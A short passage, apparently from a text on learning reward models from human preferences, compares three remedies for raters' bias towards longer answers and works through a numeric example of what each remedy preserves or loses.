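| Remedy | Where the judgement comes from | What the learner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering β | A judge that recognises biased choices | Most of what the flagged choices reveal about the reward |
| Removing the length term | A developer's decision that length should not count | Any real value of length, and of qualities that go with it |
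| Reweighting | A benchmark with known correct answers | Some of what the weakened comparisons teach, such as when not to refuse |

Suppose raters value each unit of length at w = 0.1 and have a bias of b = 0.4 towards longer answers. Removing the length term sets both to zero, so the learned reward gives no value to useful detail. If a judge flags every choice of a longer answer and those choices are removed, the learned reward could even favour short answers, because the remaining choices would mostly be for shorter ones. Reweighting would reduce the influence of length by the amount the benchmark target requires, which may not match the bias of 0.4.

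A developer who had measured b with padded copies, as described earlier, could subtract only b and keep the 0.1, provided padding is worthless to the raters.
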